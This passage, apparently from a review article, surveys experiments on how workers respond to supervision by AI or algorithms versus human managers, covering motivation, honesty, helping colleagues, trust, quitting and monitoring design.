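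The label did less harm among recruits who had been at the company longer. Tong and colleagues suggest that firms might have AI give feedback to veterans and managers give it to novices. That suggestion goes well beyond their data, since nobody in the experiment had been at the company for more than seven months.

How people respond to an AI manager may also depend on whether it gives them good or bad news. According to Abel and colleagues, Margalit and Raviv (2024) found that positive feedback motivated people less when it came from AI managers than when it came from human managers. *The Effect of Algorithmic Management on Work Performance* (2023), a study plan registered by two anonymous researchers, probably describes the same project. The researchers intended to tell online workers that either an algorithm or a member of staff had given them a desirable or an undesirable task, and then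 count their errors. They expected an undesirable task to reduce effort more, but satisfaction less, if it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

Other experiments support both parts of that prediction. In Dong and colleagues' Minecraft workplace, low ratings from the rule-based AI caused less offence than low ratings from people. A week after the food bank task, Abel and colleagues told volunteers whether their message had rated above or below the median, then asked them to write an unpaid campaign slogan. Among volunteers without performance pay, those who received bad news from the AI spent about a fifth less time on the slogan than those who received it from people. This estimate is only borderline statistically significant, but it is a reason not to assume that people who react calmly to a bad mark will keep up their effort.

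### When the judge makes no difference

People sometimes dislike AI judges less than they expect to. Marót, Palcsó and Szabó (2026), in *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*, asked 192 Hungarian employees to imagine receiving a short performance review. The text was always the same, but employees told that AI had written all of it predicted they would be less motivated and perform worse than those told that their manager had written it. The participants did no work afterwards, so the study did not test these predictions.

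In *Toward human-centered AI management*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) surveyed 488 British adults, 66% of whom disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. They then paid 504 workers on Mechanical Turk to complete a 100-question personality test, with a $1.30 bonus for taking it seriously. Half the workers expected a researcher to judge whether they had taken it seriously, and half expected an algorithm to. By the same statistical checks, 64.3% of the first group and 63.9% of the second took the test seriously. The two groups also reported similar motivation. The next day, the researchers deliberately gave a wrong verdict to half of the workers who returned. Workers thought this equally unfair whether the verdict came from a researcher or an algorithm.

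The researchers calculated that their result on seriousness was about 26 times more likely if the judge made no difference than if it did, though that ratio depends on how large a difference they allowed for. With groups of this size, the experiment could not have reliably detected it if the algorithm had lowered the share of serious workers by 9 percentage points or raised it by 8. The task also left little room for quality to vary, because people can take a personality test carelessly but not brilliantly, so there was no excellent work for an AI to overlook.

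That may be why the results differ from those for captions and fundraising messages. Doubts about a judge matter most when quality is a question of taste. They should matter less when software does another part of a supervisor's job, such as assigning tasks. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the warehouse workers who believed an algorithm had set their workload thought the process was fairer and were 15.6% more productive than those who believed a manager had set it.

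In tennis, officials are judged by a machine that hardly anyone doubts. In 2006, professional tournaments began letting players challenge a line call and have Hawk-Eye, a camera system with an average error of 3.6 millimetres, decide whether the ball was in. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared officials' original calls in 109 men's matches where players could not make these challenges and 589 where they could. Hawk-Eye had recorded where the ball landed in both sets of matches, so the researchers could identify mistakes that no player had challenged.

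Officials didn't relax when they knew that the machine would catch their errors. On balls within 100 millimetres of the line, their error rate fell by 1.1 percentage points, which could be chance. But the kind of error changed. When a ball landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line, officials wrongly called it "in" about 25% of the time without review, and that rate was 8.6 percentage points higher with review. When a ball landed just inside the line, they wrongly called it "out" 4.1 points less often with review.

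Officials probably call close balls in to avoid arguments over what happens to the point. If Hawk-Eye overturns an "in" call, the point is usually settled. But an "out" call stops play, so if it is overturned, the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, in front of a crowd and two players who may both object. Officials also adjusted during matches. After Hawk-Eye publicly overturned one of their calls, they became less likely to repeat the same mistake, especially if they had wrongly called a ball out.

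The officials were responding to the consequences of different errors, which doesn't require any change in how much they cared about accuracy. They may not have been responding to AI in particular, because players on these courts previously had no way to challenge a call, even before a human reviewer. The tournaments also did not adopt the system at random. Among events observed both with and without review, the shift was about a third smaller and no longer statistically significant.

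An error rate can stay stable while the errors become more harmful. Almog and colleagues calculate that the change in officials' behaviour makes review more valuable if both kinds of uncorrected mistake do equal harm, but less valuable if a wrong "in" call does more than about four times as much harm as a wrong "out" call. Similarly, a call handler who knows that software flags every abrupt ending but rarely detects incomplete advice could end fewer calls abruptly but leave more clients without information they need.

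## Does AI supervision make workers resist, cheat or help less?

A call handler who works as hard for a scoring program as she did for her manager may still treat her employer and colleagues differently. She may complain more, stop showing newcomers how to fill in forms, or report her calls less honestly. Most experiments on these reactions compare supervision by software with supervision by people, so they can't show whether an employer would do better with no supervision. Many also record only what people say they would do, which may not match what they do. In repetitions of Falk and Kosfeld's game, participants often reported a loss of motivation that hardly showed in their behaviour.

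### Complaints and fewer ideas

Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, argue that people feel less free when an algorithm monitors them than when a person does. People tend to believe that a human observer will understand their intentions and make allowances. They expect software to take their behaviour out of context, so they stick to behaviour that it can't misread. One student said she tried to "become like a mannequin" in exams because she feared the monitoring software would misinterpret her.

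Schlund and Zitek tested whether people resist algorithmic surveillance more than human surveillance in four studies with 1,195 people. In Study 1, 107 Americans who had experienced both described one occasion of each. They remembered having less autonomy under the algorithm and wanting more to criticize the surveillance, game it, avoid it or move to another organization. However, the two occasions may have differed in much more than whether a person or an algorithm was watching.

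In Studies 2 and 3, groups of students spent three minutes in a video meeting thinking up themes for a theme park while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" monitored them. The feed was actually an account that the researchers had set up. The monitor then told every group that it wasn't producing enough ideas. Afterwards, each student spent five minutes alone listing attractions for part of the park, and could then comment on the study. In Study 2, the assistant came into the meeting and spoke, while the AI sent a written message. Study 3 removed this difference by having both send a written message and appear without video.

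In Study 4, 814 people imagined working in telephone sales. About half read that the employer would analyse a sample of their calls to evaluate them, and the table shows the results for this half. Autonomy, the wish to resist and the intention to quit are on scales from 1 to 7.

| Study | Outcome | Algorithm | Person | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autonomy | 2.81 | 3.32 | Remembered feeling |
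| 1 | Wish to resist | 3.54 | 2.93 | Remembered wish |
| 2 | Students who criticized the surveillance | 30.9% | 6.6% | Behaviour |
| 2 | Ideas per student | 6.1 | 8.4 | Behaviour |
| 3 | Autonomy | 3.91 | 4.61 | Reported feeling |
| 3 | Students who criticized the surveillance | 11.7% | 0% | Behaviour |
| 3 | Ideas per student | 6.2 | 7.7 | Behaviour |
| 4 | Autonomy | 2.49 | 2.85 | Imagined feeling |
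| 4 | Intention to quit | 5.20 | 4.92 | Stated intention |

The difference in intention to quit could be chance (*p* = 0.072). The gaps in the number of ideas, 27% in Study 2 and 20% in Study 3, are much more striking. Schlund and Zitek had expected students to produce less as a way of regaining control. But in Study 3, students who felt less free complained more without producing noticeably fewer ideas. Schlund and Zitek suggest that the AI may instead have made students uneasy or broken their concentration. If so, the students did produce less, but not deliberately.

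The message is another possible cause, because it went to every group however many ideas the group had produced, and so must sometimes have seemed wrong. One student complained that the AI "wasn't that accurate". Students may have forgiven the same mistake in a person, or assumed that a person had some reason for saying it. The students also had no pay at stake, whereas the Mechanical Turk workers who could earn a bonus for taking a personality test seriously did so equally often whether a researcher or an algorithm judged them. Schlund and Zitek ran all four studies before the release of ChatGPT, and people who now use AI every day may expect it to understand more.

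### Helping a colleague

Employees can easily stop helping others, because no score records the help. *Deployment of algorithms in management tasks reduces prosocial motivation* (Granulo and Caprioli, 2024) reports five preregistered studies with 3,153 people, which found that people managed by algorithms have less desire to help others than people managed by humans.

*The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (TUM School of Management, 2024), an article by the research team, describes the experiment that came closest to a real job. About 1,000 online gig workers wrote advertising slogans for a German van-rental company, and either an algorithm or a person guided and evaluated them. The researchers then asked the workers to advise other people on writing good slogans. Those under the algorithm gave roughly 20% less advice, and it was worse. The two groups' slogans were about equally good,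 so a company that judged only the slogans would have missed the difference.

Multitasking doesn't explain this well, because the workers had already finished the slogans when they were asked for advice. Retaliation doesn't either, because withholding advice mainly hurts other workers. Granulo and Caprioli attribute the effect to objectification, meaning that workers under an algorithm come to see other people more as objects. None of the older theories of crowding out includes this mechanism. They mostly concern what workers think of their task, their employer or themselves, rather than of each other. A simpler explanation may be that workers who had dealt with a person expected somebody to appreciate their advice.

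The effect depends on what the algorithm does. In another of the team's studies, people read about a workplace where a manager either worked alone or used an algorithm. Using the algorithm to evaluate performance reduced their motivation to help, but using it for scheduling did not. Most current tools assist managers rather than replace them, so a call handler whose manager reads out the software's score may become less helpful too.

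The team also surveyed workers in transport, distribution and logistics. Those under algorithmic management were less inclined to help colleagues, even after the researchers allowed for income, job satisfaction and firm size. This is weaker evidence, since firms that manage by algorithm may also discourage helping in other ways, such as by leaving people less time to talk.

### Lying to a machine

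Employers rely on workers to report things nobody else saw, such as what a client said or why a job took so long. Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018), in *Honesty in the Digital Age*, tested whether people are more honest about such things when they report to a person. They asked 468 students in Zurich to flip a coin ten times, typically at home, and report the results, which nobody could check. The students earned 2 francs, about $2, for each success they reported.

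Half of all tosses should succeed. If people misreport a share *m* of their failures, the share of successes they report is

*r* = 0.5 + 0.5 × *m*,

so *m* = 2*r* − 1. A group that reports 60% successes has therefore misreported about 20% of its failures, although nobody can tell which individuals lied.

| Way of reporting | Received by | Successes reported | Failures misreported |
|---|---|---|---|
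| Voice call | Person | 53.8% | 7.6% |
| Text chat | Person | 55.9% | 11.8% |
| Automated voice call | Machine | 60.1% | 20.2% |
| Online form | Machine | 61.7% | 23.4% |

People misreported about three times as many failures on the form as in a call to a person. The automated call used recordings of the experimenters' voices, but this made little difference. Misreporting seems to have depended on whether a person was there to form an opinion of the participant. An honest group would report eight or more successes 5.5% of the time. Participants did so 8.4% of the time with a person and 20.9% with a machine. Less suspicious results of six or seven successes were about equally common with both. This fits Ellingsen and Johannesson's idea that people behave well partly to earn esteem. A machine that visibly watches may deter cheating better than a recorded voice, since Maréchal and colleagues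 cite an experiment in which a humanlike robot observer reduced cheating about as much as a human one.

The machines in Zurich only recorded answers, whereas supervisory software also checks them. Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025) added a check in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*. In Paderborn, 170 students each drew a numbered card in private, nearly always a 2, and reported a number from 1 to 6. One student per session won €15 times the number they reported. A person or an algorithm then decided whether to check the winner's card and whether to reduce the prize for a false report. Some students knew the exact rules for these decisions, while others knew only whether a person or an algorithm would make them.

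| | Person, known rules | Algorithm, known rules | Person, hidden rules | Algorithm, hidden rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 48 | 41 | 43 | 38 |
| Overstated their number | 48% | 49% | 40% | 58% |
| Claimed the maximum | 13% | 10% | 21% | 47% |
| Average overstatement by those who cheated | 2.3 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.7 |

When students knew the rules, whether a human or the algorithm applied them made no clear difference. When the rules were hidden, students who cheated did so by a larger amount with the algorithm than with a human auditor (*p* = 0.044), and nearly half of those who cheated with the algorithm claimed the maximum. The differences in how many students cheated could be due to chance. The comparison of amounts under hidden rules includes only 17 students who cheated with a human auditor and 22 who cheated with the algorithm, so it needs to be repeated with a larger sample.

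Doubts about the algorithm's accuracy probably don't explain the result, because the great majority of students thought people were more likely than the algorithm to make mistakes. Protte and Mir Djawadi suggest that an inflated claim feels dishonest when a person checks it but more like a harmless gamble when a machine does. The students knew the rules and could weigh the odds, which were the same under either auditor. Many workers don't know the rules well enough to do this. For example, some of the call-centre staff in Pannini and Benassi's study didn't know the criteria behind their scores.

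Software could still make a workforce more honest overall if it catches more lies. Write *e* for the discomfort of lying to a person. A worker reports honestly if

*v* + *e* + *p* × *L* ≥ *c*,

where *c* is now what she gains from a lie and *v* the value she places on honesty for its own sake. Suppose that a false entry is worth £1 to her, that *v* is 30p and *e* 50p, and that she loses £20 if her employer catches her. A manager who catches 2% of false entries keeps her honest, because the left side comes to £1.20. Software that also catches 2% does not, because *e* disappears and only 70p remains. It has to catch at least 3.5%. The restaurant program that reduced theft probably raised the chance of detection by far more than that, and it reported to a human manager, so servers still had somebody to be embarrassed in front of.

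Protte and Mir Djawadi also describe two studies of drivers. In one, ride-hailing drivers treated customers worse when algorithmic control intensified. In the other, Uber drivers were tracked more closely than taxi drivers but took profitable detours more often during surge pricing. Higher fares may explain the detours, so this comparison doesn't show that tracking caused them.

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, about 95% of participants reported honestly when they did the reporting themselves, but 75% or fewer did when they instructed a machine to report for them. The machine acted on the participants' behalf and did not supervise them.

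### Trusting an AI manager

Li and Bitterly, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, surveyed 400 food delivery riders in two Chinese cities. The same kind of AI-powered app managed all of them, but half also had human managers who checked in daily, adjusted unfair assignments and helped them challenge penalties. Riders with only the AI trusted their management less. They had a practical reason to trust it less, since nobody was correcting the software's mistakes for them.

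To remove that difference, Li and Bitterly asked 400 American employees to imagine delivery work with identical pay and monitoring under an AI system or a human regional manager. They also trusted the AI less. Li and Bitterly explain that trust depends on ability, integrity and benevolence, and that people may credit an AI with the first two but don't believe it cares about them. In further studies with more than 1,500 American employees, the gap in trust was widest when people wanted emotional support. For routine matters such as coordinating orders, people could trust an AI about as much as a person. A call handler might therefore accept software that approves her holiday but want a manager after an upsetting call.

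Using AI to keep workers safe doesn't seem to be enough to close the gap between AI and human supervision. Nikolova (2026), in *Let Me Check on You*, asked 2,172 Dutch adults to assess a workplace that was introducing human safety supervisors, AI safety monitoring or both. Respondents thought the AI systems protected workers as well as human supervisors did but were less respectful of their privacy and dignity. Compared with human supervisors alone, they expected job satisfaction to be 0.15 standard deviations lower with AI alone and 0.12 lower with both. These differences are small. Even with AI alone, a respondent would give a higher rating than someone judging the human-supervised workplace about 46% of the time. But adding human supervisors to AI monitoring barely reduced the expected loss of satisfaction, which is consistent with what Granulo and Caprioli found for helping.

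van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025), in *Algorithmic surveillance and workers’ compliance*, studied what may follow from distrust. They surveyed 435 European crowdworkers, people who do short online jobs, in three waves. Workers who perceived more algorithmic surveillance reported less trust, less fairness and more concern about privacy. These attitudes in turn predicted whether they intended to comply with the surveillance, alter it or resist it. The links with trust and fairness were stronger among workers who felt that the system took their work out of context, which was also Schlund and Zitek's explanation for the loss of autonomy. The link with privacy concerns was weaker among them, perhaps because data without context seem less revealing. However, the survey measured intentions, and workers who already distrust a platform may simply notice more surveillance.

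People's imagined reactions to AI managers may be too negative. Dong and colleagues, who ran the personality-test experiment, point out that people overestimate how strongly and for how long a change will affect them. Most people also know AI managers only from news coverage, much of it about Amazon warehouses. And when they try to predict how they would feel about an AI manager, they may instead answer the easier question of whether they like the idea of switching to one now. Studies of workers who already have AI managers often find more favourable attitudes, but these may be too positive, because workers who hated the system may have left and others may fear losing their jobs if they criticize it.

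### Who prefers the machine?

*Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) reports five experiments in which participants accepted tracking more readily when only technology did it than when people did. They worried less about being judged negatively, which made them feel more autonomous.

Schlund and Zitek found the opposite for autonomy, and the purpose of the tracking may explain the difference. Raveendhran and Fast suggest that people accept tracking more willingly when it gives them information than when it controls them. Schlund and Zitek give the example of a smartwatch that fails to count a bicycle ride. Someone who wears it for her own purposes can ignore the mistake, but she may feel she has to walk if her insurance premium depends on the count. In their Study 4, people who imagined an employer analysing their calls only to help them improve felt no less autonomous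 under the algorithm.

Freedom from judgement appeals to dishonest people too. In a second experiment, Maréchal and his co-authors had new participants report ten coin tosses, then choose whether to report another ten by call or online form. About half chose each. But people were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the form for each extra success they had reported in the first round. If an employer lets staff choose their supervisor, dishonest staff may therefore prefer the software, as may many honest staff.

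A more respectable reason to prefer software is that human managers can be biased. In their Minecraft paper, Dong and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more productive under AI management because they valued its consistency, particularly when they expected a human manager to treat them unfairly. Software can discriminate too, so workers may be wrong to expect fairer treatment from it. Schlund and Zitek cite a study which found that discrimination by an algorithm provokes less moral outrage than discrimination by a person, so workers may be slower to object when software treats them unfairly.

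The students in Protte and Mir Djawadi's study overwhelmingly thought that people have more discretion than machines, but they split about evenly over which they would want as an auditor. Discretion can help or harm the worker being supervised. A call handler whose manager gives his friends the benefit of the doubt has good reason to want software that applies one standard to everybody. A colleague who takes the most distressed clients may want a manager who knows that this is why her calls run long.

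## When should AI supervision be expected to backfire?

An employer can only infer how call scoring would affect her staff by combining experiments that each tested part of the question. Many of these experiments used students, and most used human supervisors rather than AI. They suggest that her prediction should depend on how strongly workers react, how much of the work the supervisor can enforce, and how much of it goes unmeasured.

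### How much milder must the reaction be?

In Falk and Kosfeld's game with a minimum of 10 points, 25% of agents gave an average of 9.2 points more under control, 57% gave 13.6 points less, and the rest did not change. Suppose that software imposed the same minimum and that, because software insults people less, only a fraction *x* of the negative reaction remained. Control would then change the average transfer by

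0.25 × 9.2 − *x* × 0.57 × 13.6 = 2.3 − 7.75*x*.

With the full reaction (*x* = 1), control loses about 5.5 points, as it did in the experiment. If the software halved the reaction, control would still lose about 1.6 points. It breaks even only when the reaction falls to about 30% of its original size. This threshold depends on the mix of workers. In the American replication by Burdin and his co-authors, a smaller share of agents gave less under control and a larger share gave more, so control would break even with the reaction at 49% of its original size.

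The evidence is mixed on how much software softens the reaction. The Minecraft players whom Dong and colleagues studied took less offence at low ratings from the rule-based AI, and hardly any agents in the American game resented a minimum that a neutral student had imposed. But in Dorner and Fellner-Röhling's slider task, control by an algorithm worked no better than control by a person. It is therefore uncertain whether a light requirement imposed by software would help or backfire.

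The calculation also assumes that workers give as much when software leaves them free as when a person does. Agents in the American game gave much less when the neutral student had left them free, so an employer who uses software could lose goodwill even if it causes no resentment.

### How much of the work can the supervisor enforce?

A stricter requirement can change the result even if workers resent it just as much as a looser one. The table shows Falk and Kosfeld's three minimums as a share of what agents gave when no minimum was set.

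| Minimum | Share of the free transfer it guarantees | Change in the average transfer under control |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | −51% |
| 10 | 43% | −24% |
| 20 | 75% | −5% |

Raising the minimum from 10 to 20 guaranteed another 10 points, while the amount agents gave above the minimum fell only from 7.5 to 5.4. If agents kept giving 5.4 points above any higher minimum, control would increase the total they gave once the minimum passed 21.3, or about 80% of what they gave freely. Falk and Kosfeld tested no minimum that high, and the amount given above the minimum would probably shrink as the minimum rose, so the true threshold may be higher.

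Near that threshold, a slightly milder reaction is enough for control to break even. With the minimum of 20, control reduced what agents gave by only 1.3 points on average. That gap would have closed if the 42% of agents who gave less when controlled had each withheld about 3 points less.

Supervision should therefore backfire most easily when it enforces only a small part of what people already do. Software that checks whether call handlers are logged in enforces very little, since nearly all of them do far more than log in. Software that reliably detects wrong advice enforces much more, so it would have to cause more resentment to backfire.

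### What cheap observation changes

AI lets an employer observe all of the work instead of a sample, judge its quality and tone as well as count it, and apply one rule to everyone. Each of these should strengthen discipline over measured work.

Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues (2025), in *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, studied what an employer can gain from the first two. At a large European financial company, trainers coached call-centre agents about every two weeks and used to pick three calls per agent to discuss. In 2023, the trainers of two of the five teams began receiving an AI analysis of every call, which covered hold times, topics and habits of speech such as filler words. Calls became about 60 seconds (roughly 10%) shorter. The reduction was 17% for newer agents, who put clients on hold less, and 7% for longer-serving ones, who spoke more concisely. Customers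 were slightly more satisfied, though that result is only marginally significant.

This result is encouraging for AI-assisted coaching, but it provides little evidence about how people react to being analysed, because the software processed the calls of agents in all five teams throughout the year and only the trainers' access to the results differed. The trainers also decided what to pass on, and agents never saw the data directly.

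Complete observation may do harm that this comparison could not detect. Once tone counts towards a score, a handler who is kind to a widower can no longer show her manager that she would have been kind anyway. De Rochambeau suggested that trackers had this effect on the best lorry drivers in Liberia. If some workers are kind partly to earn their manager's good opinion, scoring should raise the average warmth of calls but remove a reason to go beyond what the score rewards.

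Supervision should be less insulting when the same rule applies to everyone, since nobody has to take it personally. But AI also makes it easy to target checks at the people it predicts will shirk, and doing so loses this advantage. Kala and Lyons (2025), in *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, hired workers in an online labour market and varied whether they were under digital surveillance and whether the employer justified that decision by their earlier productivity. On average, surveillance had no significant effect on performance, but output fell when the employer didn't explain why surveillance was present or had been removed.

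AI also gives workers a reason to hold back that older theories of crowding out don't include, because a recording of someone's work can train a system to do her job. Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, showed 1,039 American workers a video about what AI can do at work. For some, the video added that employers can train such systems on data from monitoring. Those workers were more likely to say they would refuse further monitoring and less willing to document how they work. Among people with useful information in private messages or their own AI prompts, those told about this training were about 6% less willing to share it. They were also 10% more likely to accept a pay cut in return for a ban on monitoring individual work.

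These are modest differences in what people say they would do. Cullen and colleagues also model why withholding could be rational. A worker who reveals everything she knows this year makes it easier for her employer to manage without her next year, so her future pay falls. She therefore has a reason to keep some knowledge to herself even if she doesn't feel insulted. Under some conditions, the lost knowledge leaves even the employer worse off than if AI had never been available.

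### A parcel sorter and a nurse

Scanners in a parcel depot can record how fast someone sorts and whether each parcel goes to the right place, which is most of what the employer wants. Software on a hospital ward can record whether a nurse cleans her hands or gives a drug on time, but it is much less able to record whether she notices that a quiet patient looks worse than yesterday, or how she breaks bad news to a family.

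Suppose that supervision improves measured conduct by 10% and worsens unmeasured conduct by 10%. If measured conduct makes up 90% of the value of the sorter's work and 30% of the nurse's, the sorter's total rises by 8% and the nurse's falls by 4%. The employer breaks even when measured conduct makes up half the value. If unmeasured conduct worsened by only 5%, she would break even when it made up a third, and the nurse's total would fall by just 0.5%. These numbers are invented, and the real ones would vary between workplaces, but the table shows the direction the evidence suggests for each kind of conduct.

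| Conduct | Parcel sorting | Nursing |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Rises | Rises on recorded tasks |
| Quality | Rises, because scans reveal misrouted parcels | Rises on recorded checks, falls on difficult judgements |
| Honesty | Rises where a scan can contradict the worker | Uncertain, and may fall in notes that nobody can check |
| Helping colleagues | Falls | Falls, and matters more |
| Total | Rises, unless many workers quit | Falls if unrecorded care makes up most of the value |

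The predictions about effort have the best support, from studies of fundraisers, Nairobi minibuses and hospital badges. The prediction about difficult judgements relies mainly on Herz and Zihlmann's study of photo workers, whose losses were proportionally largest on the hardest pictures. The predictions about honesty and helping are much less certain because they rely on a few experiments with students and online workers.

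Unmeasured conduct doesn't always decline either. In *Conspicuous monitoring and remote work*, an experiment in Kenya, remote workers improved even at unpaid parts of the job, perhaps because they didn't know exactly what the monitors would notice and so had a reason to do everything well. A published scoring formula removes that uncertainty.

The nurse probably also has more intrinsic motivation to lose. Nikolova surveyed Dutch adults, who expected work to be less meaningful and less valuable to society under AI safety monitoring than under human supervisors, though the differences were only about a tenth of a standard deviation.

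Meyer and Schröder (2026), in *Digital Monitoring and Job Satisfaction*, give a reason to doubt that workers in skilled jobs will mind monitoring most. The link between perceived surveillance and lower job satisfaction was somewhat stronger among employees with little autonomy, who may be more like the sorter than the nurse. This evidence is limited and correlational, and a dissatisfied sorter may still sort just as many parcels. But the finding suggests that resentment could be worse in the jobs where measured output rises.

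A researcher's work, like the nurse's, is hard to score, and it also depends on expertise that nobody has written down. Such expertise seems common. In Cullen and colleagues' survey, more than 80% of workers said they had knowledge of client interaction and project management that went beyond their firm's documents. If researchers fear that recordings will train their replacements, they can explain less, keep their failed attempts private or move their best discussions to unrecorded channels, and an employer would struggle to notice.

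### Better AI judges

Current AI judges are more capable than the models in the experiments of 2024 and 2025, and workers may come to trust them more. But Abel and colleagues roughly estimate that doubts about the judge's ability explained only about a quarter of the effort lost among less committed food bank volunteers, so better accuracy alone would probably not restore all of it.

Workers also have to learn that the AI supervisor is accurate. The debt collectors in Tong and colleagues' experiment distrusted the AI's feedback even though it was almost always right. A reputation for accuracy might take years to form, and one error that many workers hear about could damage it.

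Better AI should matter mainly because it makes more of the work measurable. In the invented example, if software could judge how thoroughly the nurse hands over her patients or explains a treatment, the measured share of her work might rise from 30% to 55%. That would turn her 4% loss into a 1% gain. The remaining 45%, which is the hardest to observe, would still get worse.

More capable AI could increase resistance too. A system that can judge an expert's work well may soon be able to do that work, which gives experts more reason to fear replacement and withhold what they know. And if people start to believe that AI really understands, a low mark from it may hurt as much as one from a manager.

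### Will workers get used to it?

People who resent a scoring system in its first month may hardly think about it after a year, but they may also stop responding to the discipline. Habituation therefore makes supervision worthwhile only if the resentment fades faster than the effect of the discipline. In the calculation for the minimum of 10, halving both the gain and the negative reaction would still leave a loss of 2.7 points, down from 5.5.

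Few researchers have followed workers for long enough to find out. Those in the hospital study saw gains in hand cleaning begin to fade and warned that managers "cannot simply 'monitor and forget,'" UCLA Anderson Review reports. The fading gains are evidence that discipline can weaken, but the researchers did not track whether resentment weakened too.

The review *The algorithmic management paradox* describes the evidence on long-term performance as weak because many studies survey workers at a single moment, cover one platform, or measure feelings instead of later performance. No field study has yet shown whether people who dislike an AI supervisor at first come to accept it or simply stop complaining.

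Workers who have never worked without such supervision may react less to it, as Herz and Zihlmann cautioned. The research on East Germans also suggests this, but it concerns the effects of upbringing, which takes a generation to change, much longer than a probation period.

### Who stays and who gets hired?

Workers who dislike supervision can also leave, which changes the predictions for the parcel sorter. Cai, Luo and Wang tested this with human monitors at a Chinese electric-car factory (*Money or Monitoring*, 2025). Plant staff already made about 11 short visits a week to each group of production-line workers. For six weeks, randomly chosen groups were assigned one extra visit a week, in which a monitor spent about eight minutes rating each worker on a form.

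Managers' evaluations of new hires rose by 3.1 points from an average of 81.3, with the clearest gains in quality and safety. But the share of new hires still at the factory at year's end was 12.5 percentage points lower in the groups with extra monitoring. The gap appeared about a week after the visits began. The people who left were not noticeably worse workers than those who stayed, so the factory was not just losing its weakest recruits sooner.

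Replacing a worker cost the factory 2,193 yuan, so the additional departures cost about 274 yuan per monitored worker. The researchers estimated the benefit at about 116 yuan per worker over the six weeks. The monitors' time cost about 17 yuan. Even if AI had made the observation free, the factory would still have lost money, because nearly all of the cost came from people quitting.

That conclusion depends on how long the benefit lasts. At the estimated rate of 78 yuan a month, better work would cover the cost of the departures after about three and a half months, if the improvement continued and no more departures resulted. The experiment doesn't show whether the improvement would continue. The effect on managers' evaluations grew over the following months, but the effect on performance bonuses peaked within the first two months and then declined.

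The workers also don't seem to have left because they felt singled out. Those whose neighbours also received extra visits were no more satisfied than those whose neighbours didn't, although with only 33 monitored groups, the researchers could have missed a difference. If the workers disliked the scrutiny itself, using software to apply it to everyone would not remove the problem.

Departures can also hide the damage from anyone who studies the firm later. In the ordinary version of the American game, 38 agents gave an average of 21.2 points when free and 17.5 under control. If half of the 16 who gave less under control left, the remaining 30 would give 17.2 when free and 17.1 under control, so a researcher who arrived then would conclude that control did no harm. The firm would still be getting about 4 points less per worker than the original group gave when free.

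The loss is so large because the agents who resented control were also the most generous. Even after cutting what they gave, they gave 18.8 points, compared with 11.6 from the agents who gave more because of control. The workers who left the factory did not fit this pattern. They were neither better nor worse than the rest, although the factory's managers could compare only conduct they had observed.

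Supervision might also change whom employers look for. Leal (2025), in *Hiring Intrinsically Motivated Agents*, had 96 people, mostly students, act as managers and value 20 workers for two simulated jobs. The managers knew how well each worker did sums and how generously each had shared tokens with a stranger. In one job, workers gained nothing by shirking, and the managers valued them almost entirely for ability. In the other, workers could earn money by shirking at the manager's expense. The managers gave generosity more weight for that job, but still valued one more correct sum about three times as much as one more shared token.

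If real employers behave similarly, AI that makes shirking unprofitable also removes their main reason to hire conscientious people. A depot might sensibly recruit for speed alone. But if a hospital did the same because its recorded tasks looked secure, unrecorded care could decline over some years even though no individual nurse had become less caring.

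## Which designs limit the damage?

An employer who uses software to score her staff's calls must still decide whose calls to score, what to tell staff and who can overrule a score. Researchers have tested several of these choices, and the most careful tests concern whom a rule covers and who agreed to it. Those tests used people as principals, so an employer who relies on them has to assume that the results carry over to software.

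### One rule for everyone, with a good reason

Schnedler and Vadovic tested whether people accept control more readily if it isn't aimed at them personally, or if it protects something the employer owns. Employers already use both arguments. Verizon's 2001 code of conduct, which Schnedler and Vadovic quote, gives protecting employees and company assets as reasons for monitoring emails and searching desks.

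In an experiment in Mannheim, 102 pairs of students played one of three versions of Falk and Kosfeld's game, in which the principal could require the agent to give at least 10 points. One version was the ordinary game. In another, the principal had a 50% chance of facing a computer program that always gave as little as it could. A principal who imposed the minimum might only have been guarding against the program, so the agent had less reason to take offence.

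In the last version, the principal started with 20 points and the agent could take them all. The minimum merely stopped the agent from taking anything. The possible payments were the same as in the ordinary game, and only the description had changed.

| Version | Agents who gave less under control | Hidden cost in points | Principals who imposed the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 37% | 6.9 | 70% |
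| Principal may face a program | 9% | 2.1 | 97% |
| Minimum protects the principal's points | 11% | None | 89% |

In the ordinary game, the minimum gained the principal 8.3 points by raising low transfers but lost her 6.9 in goodwill, a net gain of 1.4. If the loss of goodwill had been only 2.1, her net gain would have been 6.2. In each of the other two versions, about a third of agents freely gave more than the minimum, so they could have withdrawn goodwill, but few did.

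The groups were small, and the complete absence of a hidden cost in the last version is due to a single agent, who gave everything under control and nothing without it. Without that agent, a hidden cost reappears, though it is still significantly lower than in the ordinary game. In the version with the program, an agent's choice took effect only half the time, so a protest was less likely to reach the principal. Still, other experiments support the idea that general rules offend less. De Chiara and his co-authors found that workers reacted less to a minimum that a chief executive imposed on both of them, and impersonal rules had lower hidden costs in the experiment on aligned incentives.

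A call centre could therefore apply the same scoring to everyone and explain that it protects clients from bad advice. But the reason has to fit what the software measures. It justifies checking that a handler gave the right deadline for a tax form, which protects the client's money, but not rating how cheerful she sounded.

### Control that both sides accept

Managers rarely work under the rules they impose. *Procedural Fairness and the Cost of Control* (Kessler and Leider, 2014) tested whether people mind a minimum less if it could also have applied to the person who imposed it, or if they agreed to it themselves. In the experiment, 464 students at the University of Pennsylvania played a similar game for 20 rounds with changing partners, and the minimum was only 4 points out of 120.

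At the start of each round, the two players could informally agree that whoever became the agent would give 40 points, leaving both with 80. Most pairs did. These agreements raised what free agents gave, so there was more voluntary giving that control could reduce. The table shows average transfers in pairs that had made the agreement.

| How the minimum came about | Other player did not want it | Other player wanted it |
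|---|---|---|
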